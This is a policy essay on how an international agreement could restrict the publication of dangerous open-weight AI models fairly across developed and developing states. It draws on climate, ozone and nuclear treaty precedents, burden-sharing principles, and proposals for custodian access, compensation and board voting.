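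Developing countries may not accept strict limits on releases. They have mostly been responding to a lack of computing power and money, and nobody has yet asked them to approve a treaty that would ban publishing new frontier models. Open source became one of the most politically important themes of the AI summit in Delhi in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly, although earlier summits had treated it as a security risk. Governments that welcomed open models there might well resist losing them.

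### Contribution to the danger

If states that contributed more to a problem owe more, the United States and China should bear the heaviest duties under an AI agreement. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reports that these two countries still produce most models. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, while most other countries had no part in building frontier models.

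The division of responsibility between the United States and China depends on what counts as a contribution. American models received about 93% of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to a RAND analysis cited by Third World Network. But these figures leave out people who run downloaded models on their own machines. Since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, China has contributed far more to the danger from released weights than its share of website visits suggests. American companies have also contributed by publishing weights, and may have contributed unintentionally through distillation of their closed models.

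Past contributions to the risk matter less for AI than for the climate. Much of the carbon dioxide that factories emitted a century ago is still warming the planet. Old model weights also remain available, but they add little danger once people can download much more capable ones. Meta's first LLaMA model was important in 2023 but would be of little use to a serious attacker in 2026.

Responsibility for current dangers can therefore move quickly from one country to another. A list of contributing states, like the Kyoto Protocol's, might be out of date within a year or two. It would be better for an agreement to impose duties on any state as soon as a developer in its territory has a model above the threshold.

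The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) similarly proposes sharing responsibility according to countries' development, technology and capacity for governance, while making the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. The conference is based in China, and the report's contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese AI company MiniMax. The proposal would put duties on Chinese developers as well as American ones.

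The two civil society coalitions use "contribution" in another sense, arguing that poor countries supply labour, minerals, energy and water for AI but receive little of the profit. At the WSIS meeting, the campaign group IT for Change described a worker in India who wears a head-mounted camera while folding hand towels hundreds of times a day to produce training data. This is a good reason to share the benefits of AI more widely, but it has little bearing on who should be allowed to publish a dangerous model. The worker's complaint is about pay and power, and another release would not necessarily improve either.

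### Capability and the position of China

Assigning responsibility by capability makes more states responsible, because a country can afford to help even if it has no frontier developer. Britain and Japan, for example, already test models made by foreign companies. A rich country with no AI industry could still pay for testing or help a poorer country repair its software.

Countries' AI capabilities differ greatly. Cai and Guan count more than 4,400 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. According to the World Internet Conference, African countries have less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and relative to income per person, AI chips can cost them 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries. If every country had to build a national testing institute, the expense would be small for the United States but perhaps unaffordable for a small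 African state.

The International Court of Justice similarly held that how much care a state must take to prevent environmental harm depends partly on its capabilities, so developed states must meet a more demanding standard. If governments applied this idea to AI, a state with expert testers would have to examine its companies' models more thoroughly than one without them.

China is difficult to place because it negotiates alongside developing countries but has some of the world's leading AI companies. Environmental lawyers have the same difficulty. The Court described a spectrum with developed states at one end and the least developed at the other. Between them it placed states that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a lot and have the means to act. Judge Xue objected that this middle group would contain 110 countries, lacked specific criteria and had no basis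 in the climate treaties. Rajamani replies that the treaties don't give specific criteria for the other groups either. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues for moving away from the rigid division between developed and developing countries so that emerging economies contribute more.

China's own diplomacy makes it hard to treat the country mainly as a recipient of help. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026) presents China as a pioneer in building other countries' AI capacity. The ambassador also defended every country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, a right that benefits Chinese companies when other countries choose their models.

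An AI agreement would not need to settle whether China is a developing country. Because its average income is lower, China could reasonably pay less per person than the United States into a common fund. But income does not affect whether the Chinese government can test Kimi K3 or stop Moonshot from publishing a successor. China has the same kind of capability as the United States to do these things, and should have the same duty.

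### Need and vulnerability

Countries that import AI did little to create the danger and have less money to deal with it, and some depend on models they can download and adapt. The Court counted a state's economic and social development among its national circumstances, and under the climate convention, governments should consider the special needs of developing countries. It is therefore reasonable for importing countries to ask that an agreement protect their access to useful models.

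But a right to publish weights would do little to meet this need. A Kenyan hospital that wants a better medical model needs somebody else to provide one. If the best candidate belongs to an American company, allowing Kenya to publish weights would not help the hospital, because Kenya does not have that model's weights. The American company would need the permission, and it could not publish the weights only for Kenyans.

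Need is also a reason to limit the most dangerous releases. Countries with few security experts and old, hard-to-update equipment may suffer most when attackers obtain a better hacking model. The Court did not expressly treat vulnerability as a basis for differentiation, but Rajamani points out that the climate treaties give particular consideration to the least developed countries and small islands. In an AI agreement, the same consideration would support helping vulnerable countries with defences as well as giving them access to models.

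Importing countries are also too varied for one rule. Cai and Guan distinguish countries such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which want to shape the rules and develop their own technology, from small island states that depend on outside templates. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that some countries in the Global South could affect whether AI causes a catastrophe. India, for example, had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Abungu and colleagues also warn that people in these countries could fine-tune open models into more dangerous ones. Exempting a country because it now has no frontier developers could leave a serious gap if developers there caught up.

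### Why releases differ from emissions

Exempting some countries from emission limits can work because each country's cuts lower the world total even if other countries make none. If the exempt countries produce a tenth of the world's emissions and every other country stops emitting, global emissions still fall by nine tenths.

A published model, by contrast, is available everywhere. If nine countries keep their most dangerous models private and the tenth allows an equally capable one onto the internet, attackers in all ten can download it. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by Abungu and colleagues, argued that a single badly governed country or company could undermine the control of AI everywhere. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

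A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose ten countries produce equal emissions and each has one developer able to publish a dangerous model. Countries under the rules emit nothing and publish nothing. Exempt countries emit as before, and each has an independent 20% chance of allowing a dangerous release in a given year.

| Exempt countries | Share of emissions that remains | Chance of at least one dangerous release in a year |
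|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% |

Exempting half of the countries leaves half of the emissions but three quarters of the chance of a dangerous release. If each exempt country had a 50% chance of allowing a release, exempting five countries would raise the chance of at least one to 97%. The remaining countries would then gain very little from their restraint.

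The calculation also shows that the objection has limits. A country with no capable developer adds nothing to the chance of a release, so exempting it seems harmless, but the exemption also doesn't help the country unless a developer arrives or emerges there. An American or Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in the exempt country, send it the weights and publish them from there. The agreement could forbid such transfers, but that would keep the exempt country from receiving the only models the exemption could apply to.

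Without a compute cap, restrictions that exempt countries that are behind could still help somewhat by giving defenders more time to prepare. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability. If only developers that were 18 months behind could publish, defenders would have 14 more months. The extra time would help more with software repairs than with biological defences, and it would shrink as the exempt developers caught up.

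There is little reason to exempt developing countries from restrictions on weaker models, because a limit based on danger would let everyone publish them. A team adapting a permitted model to Yoruba, for example, would not need special treatment. An exemption would matter only for a model too dangerous to publish elsewhere, which would be just as dangerous if developed in Lagos instead of California.

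The limit on dangerous releases should be the same for all states. If each government chose its own limit, as governments choose their own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement, the most permissive choice would determine what everyone could download. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods of evaluating their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

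Other duties can still differ. The Paris Agreement itself differentiates between countries separately in each area, such as emission cuts, finance and reporting. An AI agreement could do the same:

| Duty | Should it differ between states? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous weights private | No | One release reaches every country |
| Protecting weights from theft | No | A thief could publish them everywhere |
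| Testing frontier models | Only in who does the work | A state without testers can use an international team |
| Building a national regulator | Yes, through later deadlines | Many states have no frontier developer to regulate yet |
| Paying for tests, access and defences | Yes | States differ in contribution and wealth |

### The Montreal Protocol's grace period and fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is often considered the most successful environmental treaty. It set common limits but gave developing countries more time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help them do so.

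Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year had a grace period and could delay compliance by ten years. Governments later tightened the limits, requiring developed countries to give up most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

The delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer, like global warming, depends on total emissions. A refrigerator factory in an exempt country did some harm but did not cancel the reductions elsewhere. The grace period did lead smugglers to take CFCs from countries that still produced them to countries that had stopped. But they had to transport every cylinder, and customs officers could seize it. Once a developer releases model weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing.

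A ten-year grace period for dangerous releases would therefore defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. The parties could allow extra time for duties whose delay would not defeat it, such as setting up a national regulator or writing detailed laws. Cai and Guan recommend phased governance of this kind for countries with little capacity. These countries should not delay monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer could use an unmonitored cluster to train or run a forbidden model. International inspectors could monitor the clusters until the country had its own inspectors.

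The money came from the Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990. Developed countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. For example, the fund can pay to replace a factory's equipment so that it can make refrigerators without CFCs. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors cannot decide everything alone.

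This arrangement works much better for AI than the grace period does, because helping a country to comply does not let anyone publish a dangerous model. It also resembles what developing countries have requested. Suppose a health ministry spends $1 million a year running a downloaded model, and an agreement then keeps the next version private. If vetted access to that version costs $1.6 million a year, a fund could pay the extra $600,000. It could also pay for local-language data, security repairs and computers to run the open models that remain legal.

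A fund of this kind would need more dependable income than the G77 has asked for. The group's July statement refers to voluntary financing, whereas the Multilateral Fund assigns each developed country a share based on what it pays to the UN. Donors do not always pay in full, but a fixed share at least shows who has fallen short. The World Internet Conference suggests raising more through development banks, bonds and private investment. Loans would be weak compensation, though, if poor countries had to repay the cost of complying with a rule that mainly restricts other countries' companies.

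The parties should not copy the Montreal Protocol's list of recipients either. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and has received large payments from its fund. A similar classification in an AI agreement could let China draw money intended for countries that have lost access to models, even though Chinese companies make some of the best ones. The parties could instead base payments on the access a country loses and its ability to pay for a replacement.

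Money also cannot replace everything that downloaded weights provide. A factory that has converted its equipment owns the new machines and can keep using them whatever happens to the fund, but access to a hosted model can end at any time, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026. Payments for access would need to come with a long contract, or with a custodian that runs the model in the region and does not depend on one government's permission. Each additional custodian would slightly increase the risk of a leak, so a few regional centres might be better than one in every country.

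Developing countries also secured a provision in the Montreal Protocol recognising that their ability to meet their obligations depends on whether they receive the promised finance and technology. An AI agreement could likewise postpone a poor country's duty to build a regulator if the funds did not arrive. But the limit on dangerous releases would have to apply from the start, whether or not the donors had paid.

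## Whether those who bear most of the burden are treated fairly

Even if every state had to keep dangerous weights private, the losses would be very uneven. An American company that already sells its models through an API would have to change little. Chinese developers would lose much more, and so would the firms and researchers who build on open models and the states that would have to rely on foreign APIs.

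### Who loses from strict release rules

Publishing weights is part of how Chinese companies compete. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, give several reasons, including prestige abroad and the chance to undercut American laboratories that charge for access. Webster adds that a strong open release helps a start-up attract investors and staff. Publishing weights also saves chips, because people who download a model run it on their own hardware. Chinese companies have trouble getting enough chips to serve many users while training their next models. A rule that every capable model be offered only through an API would therefore burden Moonshot more than Anthropic, partly because of American export controls on chips.

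Under a strict rule, Moonshot could still sell access to Kimi K3, but it would lose the advertising that the free model provides. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's revenue from paid API access has reportedly tripled since it published Kimi K3, and large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with the company to offer the model. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business, and it probably has more ways than Moonshot to replace the advertising from a free model.

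These companies might lose the freedom to publish even without an international agreement. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In October, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that China's draft export controls could mark a shift away from open weights. The ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-sourcing is evidence against such a shift. If Beijing does close its best models, an agreement will add little to the developers' losses. Importing states would be worse off without one, because they would lose the models and get nothing in return.

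Firms and researchers who build on open weights could keep the models they already have, but those models would fall further behind newer ones each year. A start-up that needed a newer model would have to rent it, perhaps from a competitor. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open models. An agreement that also bound those countries would remove the worry about leadership.

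Governments also depend on open weights. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. About a third build or adapt models. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Three-fifths of the foreign models that governments adapt are American, though China's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The wider public has moved towards Chinese open models faster, and downloads of them overtook downloads of American ones in 2025, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

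Many of these governments publish weights themselves. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found that 43 of 50 government-backed language model projects had released weights in some form or planned to, while only three were clearly closed. A ban on publication would therefore both cut off these states' imports and stop them from sharing their own work.

Most of their models are much weaker than the leading ones, but a low compute cap could still cover them. One example is A.X K1, which a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom built with government support. It uses 33 billion of its 519 billion weights at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active weight per token:

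6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is twice the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The same calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. CNAS places Apertus below the frontier, but the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with a Meta model. If the parties banned the release of every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, they would block many models like Apertus along with dangerous ones.

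For governments that want control over a model, an API is a poor substitute for its weights. According to CNAS, most of them understand sovereignty as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's API or licence. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them a good reason to want this. According to Lawfare, the suspension was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Two days later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Chatham House also describes a legal worry that American authorities can use the US CLOUD Act of 2018 to compel companies based in the United States to hand over data.

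However, downloaded weights give a state only limited independence. Sharma points out that a country also needs chips, cloud services and engineers, and that it will soon want the next version of the model, which the supplier may withhold. In 2025, Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A strict release rule would take away such a country's control over new versions, but the country has always depended on foreign suppliers.

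### What governments said at the UN

When world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

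Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would control access to the technology. Pakistan might therefore accept a limit on releases if the leading states could not use it to choose who gets the best models.

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has a right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. This is a stronger objection to a compute cap than to a restriction on releasing weights, because a state can build and use its own model without releasing the weights.

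Nigeria objected to putting risk first. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but also saw uses in healthcare, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. If Argentina stayed out of an agreement, developers might be able to publish model weights from there.

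Other governments were more concerned with who writes the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the opportunity to shape them. At the Security Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to developing countries receiving standards they had little part in creating, Dunya News reported.

Some leaders also supported stricter controls. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore creating an international institution. By the Norwegian government's count, 22 leaders backed the appeal at its launch, equivalent to a little over a tenth of the UN's members.

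The statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote don't mention open weights, so they are weak evidence that these governments would defend the publication of dangerous models. An agreement could give Pakistan secure access and Barbados a vote while keeping those models private. Nigeria would be harder to satisfy, because it might see any strict limit as paranoia until somebody demonstrated the danger.

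### Who should pay

Philosophers have developed principles for sharing burdens like these mainly in the debate about climate change. In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), Henry Shue argued that those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others should carry extra burdens to restore equality, that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort, and that everyone should have an adequate minimum when others have far more than enough. For climate change, all three principles implied that the rich industrial countries should bear the burden.

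In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), Simon Caney found gaps in the principle that polluters should pay. Some polluters are dead, and others could not have known they were doing harm. People sometimes propose charging whoever benefited from the pollution instead, but Caney pointed out that this is a different principle, because someone can benefit from harm without causing it. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), he proposed that polluters should pay unless this would push them into poverty, and that people who can afford it should cover the rest. Those whose wealth came from injustice would owe more.

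The table applies these ideas to a rule against publishing dangerous weights.

| Party | Did it cause the danger? | Does it gain from the rule? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American laboratories | Partly, by developing abilities that others copied | Yes, through less competition | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Yes, through past releases | Only from greater safety | To some extent |
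| Rich states without a frontier developer | Very little | Yes, from greater safety | Yes |
| Poor importing states | Very little | Safer, but with fewer models | No |

On every principle, closed American laboratories should pay a substantial share. Poor importing states should pay little or nothing, even though the restrictions would make them safer too.

The principles conflict over Chinese developers. If Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 made more work for security teams around the world, there is a case for charging Z.ai part of the cost. But it would be odd to charge Z.ai for a later model it kept private, because that model would create no danger from publication. The polluter-pays principle is better suited to harm from past releases than to losses from keeping future models private.

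They also conflict over a rich country without a frontier developer, such as Switzerland. On Caney's view, such a country should help pay for whatever the responsible companies do not cover.

It seems fairest to first charge the companies that profit from the restriction. The parties could put a levy on API sales of models that are too dangerous to publish, since the rule protects those sales from free competitors. If a fund needed $300 million a year and the sales were $60 billion, the levy would be 0.5%. A Chinese company that moved its best model to an API would pay the same rate. Rich states could make up any shortfall.

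### Whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule

A restriction can be unfair even if its costs are divided fairly. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this test to a rule, one compares the strongest complaint any person would have against it with the strongest complaints people would have against the alternatives.

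Scanlon argues that many small complaints do not add up to a large one. He imagines a man called Jones trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers cannot help him without interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should help him immediately, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

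In the same way, a million people's mild annoyance at having to use an API could not outweigh one person's death in an attack. But some people would lose more than convenience. If a clinic could no longer use a model that would have detected a patient's cancer, that patient's complaint would be as serious as the attack victim's. States and companies don't feel losses, so on this view their complaints count only as far as people are worse off.

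The test is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer, as when a release gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that people should discount their complaints by the probability of harm. Without some discount, people on the ground could reject air travel because a plane might fall on them. Discounting also means that the near-certain loss of a useful medical model could count for more than a tiny risk of attack. People could still easily reject the release of a model that made a pandemic much more likely, because everyone would face a substantial risk.

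Whether a rule is fair often depends on the alternatives. Someone has good reason to reject a rule if a different one would protect other people about as well and leave that person much better off. This is a demanding standard for an agreement on AI, because it means the parties should not impose a loss they could easily prevent.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have accepted openly unequal duties before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI required all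 members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The promise of access to nuclear technology has a mixed record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has helped many countries use it in medicine, farming and power stations. But in 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales, and many developing countries objected that the exporters were changing the bargain without them. In 2008, the group exempted India from its main restriction, though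 India had kept its weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That gave countries that had joined the treaty and given up the bomb a fair reason to question what they had gained.

The nuclear powers have done the least to meet their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. The United States and Russia made most of these cuts as the Cold War ended, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. All five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are modernising their weapons, and China is building more. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no deadline. In 2017, frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear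 weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

An AI agreement would repeat the worst feature of the nuclear treaty if existing owners could keep their models above the compute cap indefinitely while nobody else could train one. India has long criticised the treaty as discriminatory for a similar reason. A rule against publishing dangerous weights is more equal because it also applies to the United States and China, but those countries could still use their strongest models in private. Anthropic warns that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Officials in Delhi or Brasília might have the same worry about a secret American model. A rule against publishing weights would not affect either model.

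The leading states' promises would therefore need dates and amounts. They could agree, for example, to open their data centres to inspectors within a year, or to accept limits on their own largest models by a certain date. Other states would also need a way to respond if the leading states missed those deadlines. The members of the nuclear treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make another extension depend on disarmament. An AI agreement could require renewal every five years, although each renewal would also give the United States or China a chance to leave.

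### Three developers above the cap

Suppose a compute cap takes effect after three developers have each lawfully trained a model above it. The developers are an American laboratory that keeps its weights closed, a Chinese company that normally publishes its weights, and a public consortium in a middle-income country. Society tolerates a residual risk of 1, as in the earlier examples. API safeguards remove 90% of a model's hazard, and the safeguards built into the weights remove 20%.

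| Developer | Hazard | Residual risk over an API | Residual risk with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American laboratory | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Open Chinese developer | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Public consortium | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The parties are considering four rules. The last one combines the common test, secure access to models that fail it, and payment for some of the losses.

| Rule | Effect on risk | Who pays | Strongest complaint |
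|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any model above the cap | No model exceeds 0.8, and the consortium's falls to 0.1 | The Chinese developer, the consortium and their users | The consortium's users lose a model that was safe enough to publish |
| Common residual-risk test | No model exceeds 0.8 | The Chinese developer and its users, while the American laboratory pays for inspections | Hospitals abroad lose the Chinese model and may have no secure substitute |
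| Exemptions by state | Up to 4 if China is exempt | Anyone whom attackers harm, and developers elsewhere that must still comply | Victims suffer from a model that the rule would have stopped in another country |
| Common test with guaranteed access and compensation | No model exceeds 0.8, with a small added risk of leaks | Companies that sell restricted models, and rich states | The Chinese developer still cannot publish |

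A ban reduces risk slightly more than the common test does, because it lowers the risk from the consortium's model from 0.8 to 0.1. But 0.8 is already within the limit everyone else must meet. The consortium may also be unable to pay for an API service, and then a country's universities and clinics would lose the model altogether. They could reasonably reject the ban in favour of the common test.

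The common test also burdens the American laboratory, whose model would fail if inspectors found that its safeguards removed only 80% of the hazard.

The Chinese developer can object that it has to give up its usual way of doing business while the American laboratory does not. This is a real loss, but publishing its model would expose other people to four times the tolerated risk, and those people have the stronger complaint. The developer has a better objection about chips, because the United States would be asking it to serve customers from its own machines while limiting the machines it can buy. The United States could address this by letting it buy chips for monitored data centres that only serve customers. This would carry some risk, because inspectors cannot easily verify that nobody there is using a model for dangerous work.

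Exempting developers by state works badly in this example. If China counts as a developing country, its developer can publish a model with a residual risk of 4. If China doesn't count, the exemption doesn't help the consortium now, because the consortium's current model already passes the common test. The exemption would start to matter if the consortium trained a successor with a hazard of 3. Publishing that model would create a residual risk of 2.4, and the consortium's own citizens would be among those exposed.

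Guaranteed access answers the hospitals' complaint under the common test. A custodian could run the Chinese model for users in other countries, though this creates another copy that someone might leak. If the chance of a leak is 2%, the model's expected residual risk is:

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.57

This is 0.07 higher than without the custodian but still well below the limit. The hospitals can get most of what they need for so little extra risk that they have good reason to reject a common test that does not guarantee access. The argument depends on whether the parties keep the guarantee, and the record of the nuclear treaty gives reason to doubt that they will.

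### Access that a supplier cannot easily withdraw

Nuclear policy also offers a more encouraging example. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. A country that follows the safeguards rules can buy fuel from the reserve if something like a political dispute cuts off its normal supply. The reserve holds enough to fill one large reactor. It gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for weapons.

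A reserve of AI models would have to work somewhat differently, because reactor fuel lasts for years after delivery, while access to a hosted model can end immediately. The custodian would need its own copy of the weights, chips it controls, and a legal right to keep running the model if the original developer or its government objected. The custodian should have to give notice before changing a model. It could immediately suspend an individual user for misuse, but only the parties' joint body should be able to cut off a whole country.

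The custodian should also have more than one site. CNAS (2026) noted in April that the United Arab Emirates' rules on keeping data inside the country had limited its use of backups abroad, which made its cloud services less resilient. Two custodians in the same region could back each other up if their governments agreed on how to protect the data. To reduce worry about the CLOUD Act, the custodian could be based outside the United States and store its logs in the region. It would still need to examine those logs for misuse, so a ministry would have less privacy than with a downloaded model.

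Access to only one model would give its supplier a strong bargaining position. Sharma describes this problem with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, and Ethiopia accepted partly because the loan did not require it to liberalise its economy. Ethiopia lost bargaining power through the deal and recovered it only by splitting a later contract between ZTE and Huawei. An AI custodian should therefore offer models from at least two countries. It should also let users fine-tune them on local data, after checking that the training examples would not remove the models' safeguards.

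### Which losses deserve compensation

Governments do not usually pay a factory to stop poisoning a river, because the factory never had a right to poison it. For the same reason, the Chinese developer in the example has no strong claim to compensation for the profits it might have made by publishing a dangerous model. It has a better claim to recover part of what it spent on training before the rule was announced. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it similarly compensated owners who had bought them legally.

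If the company spent $100 million on training and can expect to recover $70 million by selling API access, it should be able to claim no more than $30 million. It should receive nothing for a model it began training after the announcement. Otherwise developers could build dangerous models to be paid for withholding them. Something like this happened under the Kyoto Protocol, when factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms during the production of a refrigerant. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants had produced more of the gas while they could claim credits for destroying it.

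Users often have a stronger claim to compensation than developers. A university that spent two years adapting a model for local schools did nothing dangerous, but a release rule could leave it unable to download the next version. The fund could pay to move the university's work to the custodian's servers or to a weaker model that remains open. That cost would also be easier to calculate than a developer's lost opportunities, because the university would have bills for the work.

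### A vote on the tolerated risk

Barbados wants a say in the rules, so neither money nor access would satisfy it. The IAEA's board has 35 members. It chooses 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 with attention to regional balance. An AI body could similarly guarantee seats for states with frontier developers and fill a larger number by election.

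The board should decide how much risk to tolerate and leave the testing of individual models to technical staff. If it voted on each model, governments could trade approvals for political favours. Changing the risk limit could require a majority of the frontier states and a majority of the elected ones. The United States and China could not then tighten the rules to protect their companies, and importing states could not loosen them just to get better models. A deadlock would leave the existing limit in force.

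Votes would be of little use to a government that could not judge the evidence. The Wire China warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials may get some release decisions wrong. The elected states would need their own advisers, access to confidential test results and the right to ask for a second test. Developers, including the consortium, should have the same right when a test goes against them. Without it, the consortium might find it harder than a large company to challenge the result.
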